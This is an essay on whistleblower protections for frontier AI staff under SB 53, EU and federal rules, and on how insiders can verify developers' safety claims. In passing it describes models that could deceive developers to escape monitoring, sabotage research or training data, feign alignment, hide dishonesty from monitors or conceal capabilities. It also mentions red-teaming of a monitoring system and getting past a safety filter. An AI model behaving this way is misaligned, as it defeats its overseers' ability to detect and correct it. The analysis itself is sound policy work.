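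The ban does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. A chief executive who repeats a subordinate's summary, without knowing that it left out the worst result, might escape liability. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators added this exemption to address opponents' concerns and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company that has just crossed the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that clause.

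Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. Large developers must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, along with the results. Leaving out a bad result could breach that duty or make the summary misleading. But if a worrying result comes from an experiment that was never part of a formal assessment, the developer may lawfully keep it private.

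### What the reporter has to believe

None of these laws requires the reporter to be right. SB 53 and section 1102.5 require "reasonable cause to believe", the federal bill requires a reasonable belief, and the EU directive requires reasonable grounds to think the information was true when it was reported. Ganz and Koch explain a reasonable belief as one that a person with similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances. Illinois requires good faith, which mainly means honesty.

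Suppose the tester asks the model 20 questions about a pathogen and judges that 12 of the answers would help a weapon-maker. A later review finds that every answer left out a crucial step. She was wrong, but another competent tester could have read the answers the same way, so both standards protect her. If she had instead concluded from one odd reply that the model was plotting to escape, she might have been honest, but few of her colleagues would have agreed. The good-faith standard might protect that report, but the reasonableness standard probably would not.

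SB 53 uses both standards. A large developer must let safety staff use its anonymous internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. The ban on retaliation applies only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but far-fetched worry may therefore use the channel and still be unprotected if the company identifies them.

Bullock and Arnold expect the federal bill would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. An employee who thinks the industry will lose control of its models within ten years would need to point to something more specific, such as a test result or a decision to skip a test. For the same reason, the bill would probably not protect the general concerns in the 2024 open letter.

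### Whom the law covers

The danger rule in SB 53 covers only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths after someone steals a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The tester clearly qualifies, but an engineer on the product team who sees her results in a launch meeting probably does not. Managers assign these responsibilities, so they influence how many people the law covers.

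The early draft covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, and the Institute for Law & AI called the draft's scope "close to ideal". Legislators removed contractors before the final vote, as the Assembly committee's analysis records. The final text doesn't mention former employees either.

Safety staff are employed to find dangers, and Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may therefore argue that a tester who reported one was only doing her work, not blowing the whistle. Section 1102.5 rules out this argument by protecting reports whether or not they are part of the employee's duties. SB 53 has no such clause, although its definition of a covered employee would make little sense if the argument succeeded.

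The federal bill would protect current and former employees and contractors of any employer, with no computing threshold. For example, it could protect a contractor who reports that a hospital is ignoring a dangerous fault in its diagnostic AI. The EU directive also covers volunteers, trainees, shareholders and job applicants, as long as they learned the information through work.

Outside evaluators are the most important group that the federal bill leaves out. AI companies sometimes let independent organisations test a model before release, often under an unpaid partnership. According to Gitau and colleagues, these evaluators may see that a company reported only its favourable results or set up a test in a way that was bound to understate the model's abilities. The bill would stop an evaluator's own employer from punishing her, but it would not clearly stop the AI company from ending the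 partnership. Her organisation could then lose access to the models its work depends on. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

Cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at companies listed on a stock exchange, suggest that these definitions matter a great deal. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote the law's whistleblower provision, complained that over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases had been dismissed because the Department of Labor read the law narrowly. Gitau and colleagues report that many of these cases failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court later ruled that it also covered employees of contractors.

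### Who may receive the report

Under SB 53, safety staff may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

The list omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though SB 53 requires developers to send that office their incident reports and summaries of the risks from using models internally. SB 53 would not protect the tester if she reported a lawful danger only to that office, though she might reasonably think it the right one to warn. If she were reporting a violation, section 1102.5 would protect her, since it covers reports to any government agency.

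Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for safety staff. They must update the reporter each month on the investigation and any action taken. Each quarter they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, except any whom the reporter accuses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the internal reporting duties in the new Illinois law as stronger than those in the similar Californian and New York laws. According to the official summary, LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, Illinois will also protect good-faith reports of violations under its general Whistleblower Act. The new law gives nobody a right to sue under it, so an employee who suffers retaliation would presumably have to rely on the general Act.

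The federal bill would protect reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress, as well as reports inside the company. Including Congress makes a report harder to ignore, because a member who thinks an agency has disregarded a warning can question the company at a public hearing.

In Europe a person may report to an authority without telling the company first, and the EU's AI Office has a dedicated whistleblowing channel. Ganz and Koch note that the directive requires recipients to acknowledge a report within 7 days and give substantive feedback within 3 months. SB 53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General. Even the three-month deadline is too slow for a release in three weeks, but with it the reporter at least knows when she can conclude that the authority has failed to respond. Ganz and Koch think the main reason people don't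 report is that they expect nothing to happen.

### Contracts that sign the right away

OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements showed how a company can use a contract to silence people whom the law would otherwise protect. The Institute for Law & AI noticed that the early draft of SB 53 banned any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented whistleblowing but did not mention contracts. A company could have argued that a non-disclosure agreement with one employee was not a policy. The California Legislature closed this loophole in the final text, which forbids a developer to make or enforce a contract that prevents safety staff from whistleblowing.

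Even so, the ban covers only reports that the law protects. A company may not use a contract to stop the tester from telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk, but it may still ask her to sign an agreement not to criticise the company in a newspaper, and SB 53 does not cancel that agreement.

The federal bill's ban on waivers also covers agreements to take disputes to arbitration, which usually happens out of public view. But a company could leave unenforceable clauses in its paperwork, and Gitau and colleagues point out that these would still deter employees who don't know their rights or can't face a dispute. They suggest copying the SEC rule that makes it unlawful to impede a report, which was the basis for the 2024 complaint against OpenAI.

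SB 53 addresses the same ignorance by requiring developers to tell safety staff about their rights, either with a notice in the workplace or in writing every year. This costs developers little and is probably useful. In the invented case, the tester would already know when she found the result that she could take it to the Attorney General.

### Proving retaliation and making up for it

Employers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for making a report. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell from these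 facts who is right, so it matters a great deal which side must prove its account.

Under SB 53, the employee has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the action taken against her. The company then has to show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. If the tester's managers fired her six weeks after her report and called it a restructuring, they would need strong evidence, such as a plan from before the report that listed her job among the cuts. The federal bill adopts a similar test from an aviation law. In the EU, once a person shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to justify its action.

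Gitau and colleagues want to add to the federal bill a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, as California's SB 497 already provides. A company could still rebut the presumption, or easily avoid it by waiting until the 90 days had passed.

These rules help only if the report qualifies for protection. Concerns about child safety in a consumer product usually would not involve a single incident that injures more than 50 people, so someone in the OpenAI executive's position might never benefit from the burden of proof in SB 53.

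The main strength of SB 53's remedies is speed. If an employee shows reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, a court can issue a temporary order while the case continues, for example to keep her in her job. In deciding, the court has to consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. Such orders partly answer the complaint that protection comes only after years in court. The employee can also recover her lawyer's fees if she wins.

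The federal bill has no equivalent order. An employee would complain to the Department of Labor and could sue in federal court, with a jury, if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs.

Double back pay may not cover what AI staff lose. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% is equity. If half is equity and a court counts only salary as back pay, doubling a year of lost salary produces about $557,000, roughly what the engineer would have earned that year anyway. It would not make up for equity from earlier years that the company stops her from selling. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested equity, so Gitau and colleagues want the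 bill to include it explicitly.

They also point out that many staff are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. If dismissed, these employees may have to leave the country long before any court decides their case, and the bill contains no provisions on immigration status.

### Three reports under the five sets of rules

The table applies these rules to three reports. It assumes that the reporter is a safety tester employed by a frontier developer, works where the law applies, and reports in confidence to an authority the law accepts. The Illinois column relies on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

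| What she reports | SB 53 | Labor Code § 1102.5 | EU directive and AI Act | Illinois | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company releases a model that helps with biological weapons. It breaks no American law and says nothing false. | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic | No | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the release breaches the duty to reduce systemic risk | Yes, if she believes in good faith that the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the company failed to respond appropriately |
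| The company also claims publicly that the model gives no such help. | Yes, because the false statement is a violation | Yes, because the false statement violates SB 53 | Yes on the same ground, or if the false account itself breaches EU law | Yes, because the results still show the danger | Yes on the same condition; the lie counts separately only if it breaks federal law |
| A model helps with conventional explosives that could kill 30 people. The company says nothing false. | No | No, unless the company broke another law | Only if the danger counts as a systemic risk, for which the AI Act sets no casualty figure | Yes, on the same condition as above | Yes, on the same condition as above |

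California's rules protect the report about the explosives least, and a lie by the company would not necessarily strengthen that protection. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, but this danger is too small and of the wrong kind to count. If the company falsely claimed that the model gave no help with explosives, the tester would need to find another law that the claim broke, such as a rule against deceptive advertising. The tester would not need another law if the company were a large developer that also lied about following its safety framework.

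The federal bill would fill this gap, which is a strong argument for passing it even though California has acted. But Gitau and colleagues note that the bill covers only violations of federal law. An engineer outside the safety team who reported that the company had violated SB 53 would therefore have to rely on California's own protections. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include violations of state AI laws.

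### Trade secrets, weights and dangerous details

A ban on retaliation protects the tester's job, but the company may still be able to sue her for what she disclosed. Unpublished test methods and results may be trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit and criminal charges.

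Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has provided federal immunity for confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking, including disclosures to a lawyer, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. This immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill expressly fills this gap. A court might treat a lawsuit against the tester as retaliation, which both would forbid. But the federal bill protects only a "lawful act", and a company could argue that revealing a trade secret to report a danger that breaks no law does not qualify. Ganz and Koch recommend stating clearly that people who make protected reports are immune from civil and criminal liability.

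The ban on false statements helps here too. Once the company lies about the test results, the tester suspects a violation of law, so the federal immunity covers her if she sends the file in confidence to an official or a lawyer. The press officer who reports the same lie has less protection. The immunity would protect him from a trade-secret lawsuit, but section 1102.5 does not protect employees who reveal trade secrets, so he might still lose his job for attaching the file. He would be safer telling the Attorney General that the statement was false and which documents to request.

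Companies have good reasons to want some limit on what employees may disclose. Competitors could hire their staff to get model weights, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that companies would invest less in research if rivals could easily obtain the results. If companies are worried about secrets, the institute proposes protecting only reports to a designated office or hotline that can handle them securely. The law would then protect an engineer who reports a danger to that office, but not one who gives the weights to a new employer.

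Some details are dangerous to publish, whoever owns them. To convince a biologist at an agency, the tester may have to include her questions, the model's answers and how she got past the filter. If a newspaper printed all this, it could help someone make the weapon. Similarly, an employee who publicly announces that the company guards its weights badly also alerts thieves to the weakness.

These dangers are a reason to report confidentially to an authority, although that carries some risk too. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, so a competitor or a terrorist cannot get a copy through a records request. But the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The tester can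 reduce this risk by first describing the result in general terms and giving the detailed method only to someone qualified to check it.

### When authorities do not act

When a report is confidential, the public depends on the authority that receives it to act. From 2027, California's Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised, aggregated account of employees' reports each year. A reader might learn that the Attorney General reviewed nine reports, but not which companies they concerned or whether those companies' published safety claims were false. If the Attorney General lacks the staff to investigate, or decides not to confront a powerful company, false claims may go uncorrected.

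American law gives the employee little choice in that situation. Ganz and Koch write that protecting disclosures to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. Gitau and colleagues describe the result as "all-or-nothing", since an employee has to stay within official channels that have failed or go public and lose all protection. They propose protecting public disclosure if one of these conditions holds:

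- the employee has already reported inside the company or to an authority, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time;
- she reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health;
- she reasonably believes that reporting through those channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or to the concealment of evidence.

The protection would not cover classified information. The EU directive has similar conditions, so the proposal would be new in the United States but not in Europe. Gitau and colleagues also present the proposal as an alternative to heavier regulation, because companies could innovate freely while their staff could alert the public to risks.

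The futility condition is the hardest to keep narrow. No American agency has clear power to stop the release of a model that breaks no law, so an employee could reasonably believe that almost any report about a lawful danger would be futile. The exception would then cover most such reports, and employees could routinely go to a newspaper first. It is easier to check whether an authority failed to act, particularly if the law sets a deadline like the EU's three months. If the release is three weeks away, that deadline is too late, and the tester would need the condition about imminent danger.

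Legislators could reduce the risk further by limiting what a person may publish. The tester can show that the company misled the public by revealing that it claimed the model gave no useful help and that its own test found otherwise. She doesn't need to publish the questions, the answers, the way around the filter or the weights.

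## How an insider can check a developer's statements

A law can make a developer publish its safety results, but the developer still runs the tests, keeps the files and writes the summary. If nobody else knows what is in the files, readers have to take the summary on trust. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat transparency as a means to accountability, and say that what companies publish often needs separate verification.

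Employees can help check a developer's statements because they hold evidence that managers don't fully control. A tester has a file of test questions and answers, an engineer can see the logs, and a dozen people may have read the chat thread in which someone asked whether to leave out a bad result. Managers who edit the published report can't change what these people remember, and staff could also report the deletion of logs.

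An informed insider is someone whose work gives them knowledge that would contradict a particular false statement. If informed insiders can safely report what they know, lying becomes riskier for managers, because any of them might expose the lie. True statements should also become more believable. Leaving staff free to contradict the company is much riskier for a dishonest developer than for an honest one, so readers can give more weight to claims from a developer that does it. How much more weight depends on how many people know the truth and how likely they are to speak.

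A company can make its statements harder for an insider to check by saying less. If it writes only that it "takes biological risk seriously", the tester has nothing specific to contradict. Whistleblower protection therefore works best alongside a duty to publish specific information.

### Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed this combination in October 2024, a few weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Kokotajlo had supported that bill and Ball had criticised it. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they suggested four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

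1. When a developer first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one, it informs the public. It doesn't have to explain how it got there, and the federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
2. The developer publishes the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution.
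3. The developer publishes its safety cases, meaning its reasons for believing that its models won't cause a catastrophe. It may redact sensitive parts, and no regulator has to approve them.
4. The law protects employees who report violations of law or extreme risks, with the protections in SB 1047 as a starting point.

In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, Ball called whistleblower protection essential in a system without government audits or investigations, because it is how the government would enforce the other duties. If a company publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, an employee can give proof to the government, which can then act. Kokotajlo, who wants much more regulation than Ball does, agreed that there was little in place to tell whether companies kept their public promises.

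The proposal in effect uses employees as inspectors. This makes it cheap, and acceptable to someone as sceptical of regulation as Ball, but much depends on who the employees are. Nathan Labenz, the interviewer, pointed out that a company could get rid of likely whistleblowers or tell fewer people what it was doing. Ball admitted that he was making a bet. He guessed that perhaps 250 people at these companies really matter, and that many of them have integrity and are too valuable to lose. Kokotajlo said that protection was "definitely not a total solution", since the people who would speak up might lose their jobs or be excluded from important decisions.

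Ball's bet looks reasonable for facts that hundreds of employees know, but less so for a test result that only six people saw. Labenz also noticed that a company could get around the second measure by no longer writing down how its models should behave and training them to please users instead. Employees would then have no document to compare with the training.

### Correctness and completeness

Kolt and colleagues note that a developer may report inaccurate or incomplete information, either deliberately or by accident. A developer can mislead people by leaving out something relevant, even if everything it reports is true.

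Suppose a company reports that its model failed four tests of whether it could help with a weapon. If the model passed one of them, the report is incorrect. If the model failed all four but passed a fifth test that the company doesn't mention, the report is correct but incomplete.

An insider may need only one document to expose either fault, but vouching for the company is much harder. She might confirm that the four results are correct if she has the files. To confirm that there was no fifth test, she would have to know about everything that every team had done, which nobody knows at a company with thousands of staff.

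How much an insider can establish also depends on the kind of claim the developer makes. The developer may report a fact, such as a test score, or say that it followed a process, such as its safety framework. It may also claim that it has left nothing out, or make a judgement, such as that the remaining risk is low.

### Reported facts

Suppose a developer writes that its model correctly answered 31% of the questions in a virology test. The engineer who ran the test knows whether this is true, as do the colleagues who maintain the testing software and anyone else who has read the logs. The logs contain each question, the model's answer and the mark. An official who receives them from an insider can recalculate the score, which can come close to settling whether the statement is true.

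The test conditions cause more problems than the arithmetic. For example, the engineer might have tested three versions of the model, which scored 31%, 44% and 52%, and the company might have published the lowest score but released the version with the highest. The published score is real, but it misleads readers who assume it describes the released model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise test conditions or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. An insider can tell which version the engineer tested, how many attempts it had, and whether the safety filter was on.

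A wrong number in a developer's statement may be an honest mistake. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected a score for Claude Opus 4.6 in its *System Card* (2026) from 70.7% to 70.6%. An employee who rushed to report this discrepancy to a regulator would have been right about the error but would have wasted the regulator's time. A useful report also covers why the discrepancy matters and whether anyone warned the developer before publication.

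### Reported processes

When a company says it followed its safety framework before releasing a model, it may take several employees to confirm this. Testers know whether they ran the required tests, launch staff know who approved the release and when, and a board member may know whether the board held the review the framework promised. Their evidence consists of approval forms, minutes, emails and dates. If the framework requires a cybersecurity test before release and the test log begins two days after the launch, those dates prove the breach.

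Kokotajlo told The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of a safety procedure it had set up itself, and had told nobody. He did not think the release had hurt anyone, but he wanted companies to face questions when they broke their own rules.

Vague promises are much harder to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. If managers promise to consider a pause as appropriate and then discuss it for only five minutes, an employee with a record of the meeting can't show that they broke the promise.

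Whether an employee has found a breach can depend on a single word. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic described a commitment as applying to "all future models" more capable than an earlier one. It later changed this to "all future frontier models" to match the wording of the original promise. An employee who saw the company fail to apply the commitment to a more capable model that was not at the frontier would have found a breach of the first version but not of the second.

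A company may also have a good reason to depart from its plan. Ball argued that a safety plan can become outdated within a year, and that the company should then either update it or explain why it acted differently. A report that a company skipped a step is therefore stronger if it also shows that the company did not disclose the omission.

### Claims of completeness and the internal use of models

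A developer makes a claim of completeness when it says or implies that it has disclosed everything of a certain kind, such as all serious incidents. The most important of these claims may be about models that the company uses only internally, because outsiders can't test those models and may not know they exist.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) focuses on models that do "privileged tasks" inside a developer. These tasks shape the developer's research or infrastructure, and include writing training code, producing training data and evaluating other models. If such a model were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developer did not intend, it could manipulate safety research, put security flaws into code or corrupt the training data of its successors, even if the developer never released it.

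Regulators already ask about internal use. SB 53's quarterly risk summaries cover it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks how a company has used a model, including in developing other models. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose. They suggest asking, for example:

- which tasks the models do;
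- whether they work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- roughly how many employees can use the models.

Specific answers would give employees something to contradict. Suppose a company tells the state that its models help with programming and that a human reviews every change they make to the training code. But an infrastructure engineer at the company knows that for two months a stronger, unreleased model has been running experiments for up to two days at a time, and that nobody reviews most of its changes. She has the job logs, the model's internal name and a history of who approved each change. With these, an official could quickly establish that the company's account was false and omitted a model.

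But if the engineer had found nothing wrong, she could not have shown that the company's account was complete, because another team might have been using a model she had never heard of.

The number of informed insiders depends on how the company uses the model. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used Mythos late in the model's development. A company would find it hard to hide such use because much of its workforce would know. It could more easily hide a model that only 12 researchers were allowed to use. Ball had the impression that AI companies were dividing information into smaller compartments, partly for security. Automation may also reduce the number of witnesses. A model that works for two days without human steering needs fewer people around it than one that requires approval every few minutes, so the fewest employees may see autonomous use, the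 most worrying kind of internal use.

Companies disclose some of this themselves. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report covered two internal models, one of which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use. The company also listed several of its own lapses, including one in which unmonitored AI agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. These disclosures are a reason to take Anthropic's account more seriously, but an outsider can't tell whether the list is complete.

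Readers can also mistake a narrow claim for a complete one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". That statement would be true even if OpenAI were using a more capable model internally. An employee who revealed such a model would give the public new information but would not contradict OpenAI's statement. For an employee to be able to report an omission like this as a falsehood, a regulator would have to ask the company directly whether it uses any model more capable than those it has released.

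Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that full public disclosure of internal use could reveal a company's research strategy or push competitors to automate their own research faster. They recommend giving the public a general summary and sharing sensitive details with regulators or trusted outsiders.

This is a sensible compromise, but it makes it harder for an insider to check the developer's statements. A general summary, such as "we use models for programming", fits almost any use. The detailed version is easier to contradict, but most employees will never read it. The engineer could describe the model to the authority and let officials compare her account with the company's, but she would first have to suspect that they didn't already know. Developers could reduce this problem by letting the staff who work with a model read what the company tells regulators about it.

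### Judgements

A company that calls the remaining risk "low" is drawing a conclusion from evidence, and people who have read the same files can disagree about that conclusion. The testers and the people who wrote the risk assessment know the most. They may have early drafts, written objections and the results behind the conclusion.

Suppose nine employees review a model, and six call the risk low while three call it substantial. One of the three sends her objections to an official, who learns that the reviewers disagreed but not who was right. Her report would prove that the company said something false only if the company had made the factual claim that its reviewers were unanimous.

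Insiders can sometimes undermine a developer's judgement by showing that it rests on a false result or that the person who made it didn't believe it. If someone describes a risk as low in a published statement but calls it "serious" in a private email, the email would make it hard to defend the statement as made in good faith under SB 53.

The disagreement is usually sincere. Kokotajlo described lunchtime conversations at OpenAI about whether a model might only pretend to be aligned. Some colleagues took the possibility seriously, some expected to solve the problem when it arose, and others thought it silly. He also imagined a company that catches its model being dishonest and trains it until the monitoring system finds no more dishonesty. The model may have become honest or just better at hiding its dishonesty, and even an employee with complete access might not know which.

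Kokotajlo wanted employees to be able to take such disputes to government experts. Those experts might be wrong too, but they would not own shares in the company or have a launch to protect. When the disputed statement is a judgement, a second opinion of this kind is often the most that a report can achieve.

Safety cases would make judgements easier to check by requiring companies to give reasons. The tester can do little more than disagree if a company says only that the risk is low, but if it says the risk is low because its filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, she can look up whether that figure is correct.

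### A passage from a system card

Model reports mix these kinds of statement. Three consecutive sentences from the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 show how an insider could check each part. Nothing here suggests that any of them is false.

Anthropic first writes that Sonnet 5 is its most capable Sonnet model but "does not advance our capability frontier" compared with its more capable Opus and Mythos models. This is mainly a reported fact. Staff who had run the same tests on all these models would have the scores, and could show that the statement was false if Sonnet 5 had beaten the others on every test. It would be harder to show this if Sonnet 5 had done better on one narrow test and worse on 20, because people could reasonably disagree about whether that advances the frontier.

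In the next sentence, Anthropic writes that it tested the model's "overall level of risk in several areas", as its Responsible Scaling Policy outlines. The testers know which areas they covered, and their logs contain the dates. They could compare these with the policy and expose a required test that nobody had run. The word "several" doesn't commit Anthropic to a particular number of areas, so the testers would have to rely on the policy or on the more detailed parts of the card to show a contradiction.

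Anthropic then concludes that Sonnet 5 "poses very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". This is a judgement, so an employee who thought the risk was moderate could explain why, but her disagreement wouldn't show that Anthropic had misreported anything. She would have a much stronger case if the team had rated the risk "moderate" in its final internal assessment and someone had changed it to "very low" for publication without giving a reason. The comparison with earlier models is slightly more believable because it is unfavourable to the new one, and a company that wanted to hide bad news could have left it out.

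Anthropic does not claim in any of the three sentences that it has described every worrying behaviour it saw. It comes closer in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published a few weeks later, where it writes that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". A tester who had seen the model do something alarming that the card didn't mention could contradict this with a transcript. Anthropic might reply that the behaviour was not new, which someone could check against the records of older models, or that it was not concerning, which would be another judgement.

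### Dangers that no test revealed

An employee can't report a danger that nobody at the company has noticed. Bommasani and colleagues argue that transparency has the same limit, because what developers can usefully disclose depends on what they know, and they don't fully understand the risks of their own models.

Suppose a company's testers spend two days trying to get a model to help with a pathogen and fail. The company reports that the model gives no useful help, and its employees all believe this. Six months later, an outsider succeeds after three weeks of trying. The company's statement was wrong, but no insider had known enough to contradict it.

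*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* mentions that an AI system might conceal dangerous capabilities, so that even a careful test would miss them. Most of the companies it assessed also scored near zero for commitments to look for unknown kinds of risk.

Insiders can report that a test was weak or that nobody ran it, even if they don't know whether the model is dangerous. For example, a tester may know that she asked for four weeks and got two days. If the company has described its testing as thorough, her report gives readers a good reason to doubt that claim.

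Managers who fear a whistleblower may order fewer tests, and Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results could also discourage some developers from running rigorous tests. Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal doesn't solve this problem, because its first measure applies only once a developer has observed a new capability, and a developer that doesn't test for one has nothing to announce. Preventing this would require rules about which tests developers must run, and Ball in particular doubted that anyone could write good rules for AI at this stage.

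### What other methods can reveal

Other ways of checking a developer have different blind spots.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the company declares, and contradictions between its own statements | False results and omissions |
| Outside model tests | What the tested model does, including dangers that the company overlooked | Internal decisions, and models that outsiders can't use |
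| Audits with access to private material | Whether the company's records and systems support its claims, including claims about internal use | Records that the company hides, and changes after the audit |
| Insider reports | False results, skipped steps, and undeclared models or incidents | Anything that no employee knows or is willing to report |

Outside tests are the best way to find problems that nobody inside the company knows about. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A whistleblower could not have reported these weaknesses if nobody at Anthropic knew about them.

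Audits are the closest substitute for an insider, because auditors can look at private records. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, the highest of which could allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company. However, they say the two highest levels are not yet feasible, and that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems.

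Employees are at the company between audits, and they may know which records it didn't show the auditor. If an engineer reports an unreleased model to an authority with the power to demand documents, officials can ask for that model's logs specifically.

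## What a report, or silence, tells an outsider

Suppose the tester's company publishes its model report, which says that the new model gives no useful help with biological weapons, and nobody inside the company contradicts this claim. A reader who knows that the law protects whistleblowers may take the silence as a sign that the claim is true. The strength of that evidence depends on how many employees would know if the claim were false, and how likely each would be to report it.

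A short calculation shows which assumptions affect what an outsider can infer from a report or from silence, and roughly how much. Its inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them at AI companies, and it can't show how likely any particular company is to be lying.

### The chance of at least one report

Call the number of informed insiders N, and call p the probability that any one of them would report a false statement. Assume for now that they decide independently. Each stays silent with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one report is whatever remains:

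1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 employees know that the statement is false and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.98^20, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of a report. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of a report rises to 88%. With only five employees at 10% each, it is 41%, which is still higher than with 20 employees who are so afraid that each has only a 2% chance of reporting.

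Some people who know the truth add nothing to these figures. For example, the executive who decided to publish the false sentence knows it is false but is very unlikely to report himself.

### What an outsider should then believe

The outsider needs two more numbers. The first is how likely the statement seemed to be false before the outsider learned whether anyone had reported it. The second is the chance that somebody mistakenly reports a company that told the truth, perhaps because a tester misread her own results. The examples here use 20% for the first and 5% for the second.

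Suppose that 200 of 1,000 such statements are false and 800 are true, and that every statement has 20 informed insiders, each with a 10% chance of reporting a falsehood.

- Insiders report 176 of the 200 false statements and stay silent about the other 24.
- Somebody mistakenly reports 40 of the 800 true statements, and nobody reports the other 760.

An outsider who learns of a report should raise the probability that the statement is false from 20% to 81%, because 176 of the 216 reported statements are false. Of the 784 unreported statements, 24 are false, so an outsider who hears nothing should lower the probability from 20% to 3%.

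This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For silence, with the vertical bar meaning "given", the rule is:

P(false | silence) = P(false) × P(silence | false) ÷ [P(false) × P(silence | false) + P(true) × P(silence | true)]

= (0.2 × 0.122) ÷ (0.2 × 0.122 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.03

If each insider has only a 2% chance of reporting, silence is much less reassuring. Insiders then report 66 of the 200 false statements and stay silent about 134, so silence lowers the probability that a statement is false only from 20% to 15%. A report still raises it to 62%. For silence to lower the probability to 5%, there would have to be at least 16 informed insiders who each have a 10% chance of reporting, or 80 who each have a 2% chance.

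The starting belief matters too. Someone who distrusts the company and starts at 50% would end at 11% after silence, even in the favourable case where 20 insiders each have a 10% chance of reporting.

How much silence tells an outsider also depends on how long it has lasted. Suppose the 10% is each insider's chance of reporting over a whole year, spread evenly. In the three weeks before the release, each has a chance of about 0.6%, and the chance that any of the 20 reports a false statement is about 11%. If mistaken reports arrive just as gradually, silence up to launch day lowers the probability that the statement is false only from 20% to 18%, so journalists and regulators learn very little from it.

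### When everyone stays silent for the same reason

Colleagues don't really decide independently whether to report a concern, because they hear the same explanation from the same managers and may all own shares that would rise in value after the same launch. If a company lawyer tells a whole team that the results are confidential, everyone on it may conclude that they can't speak.

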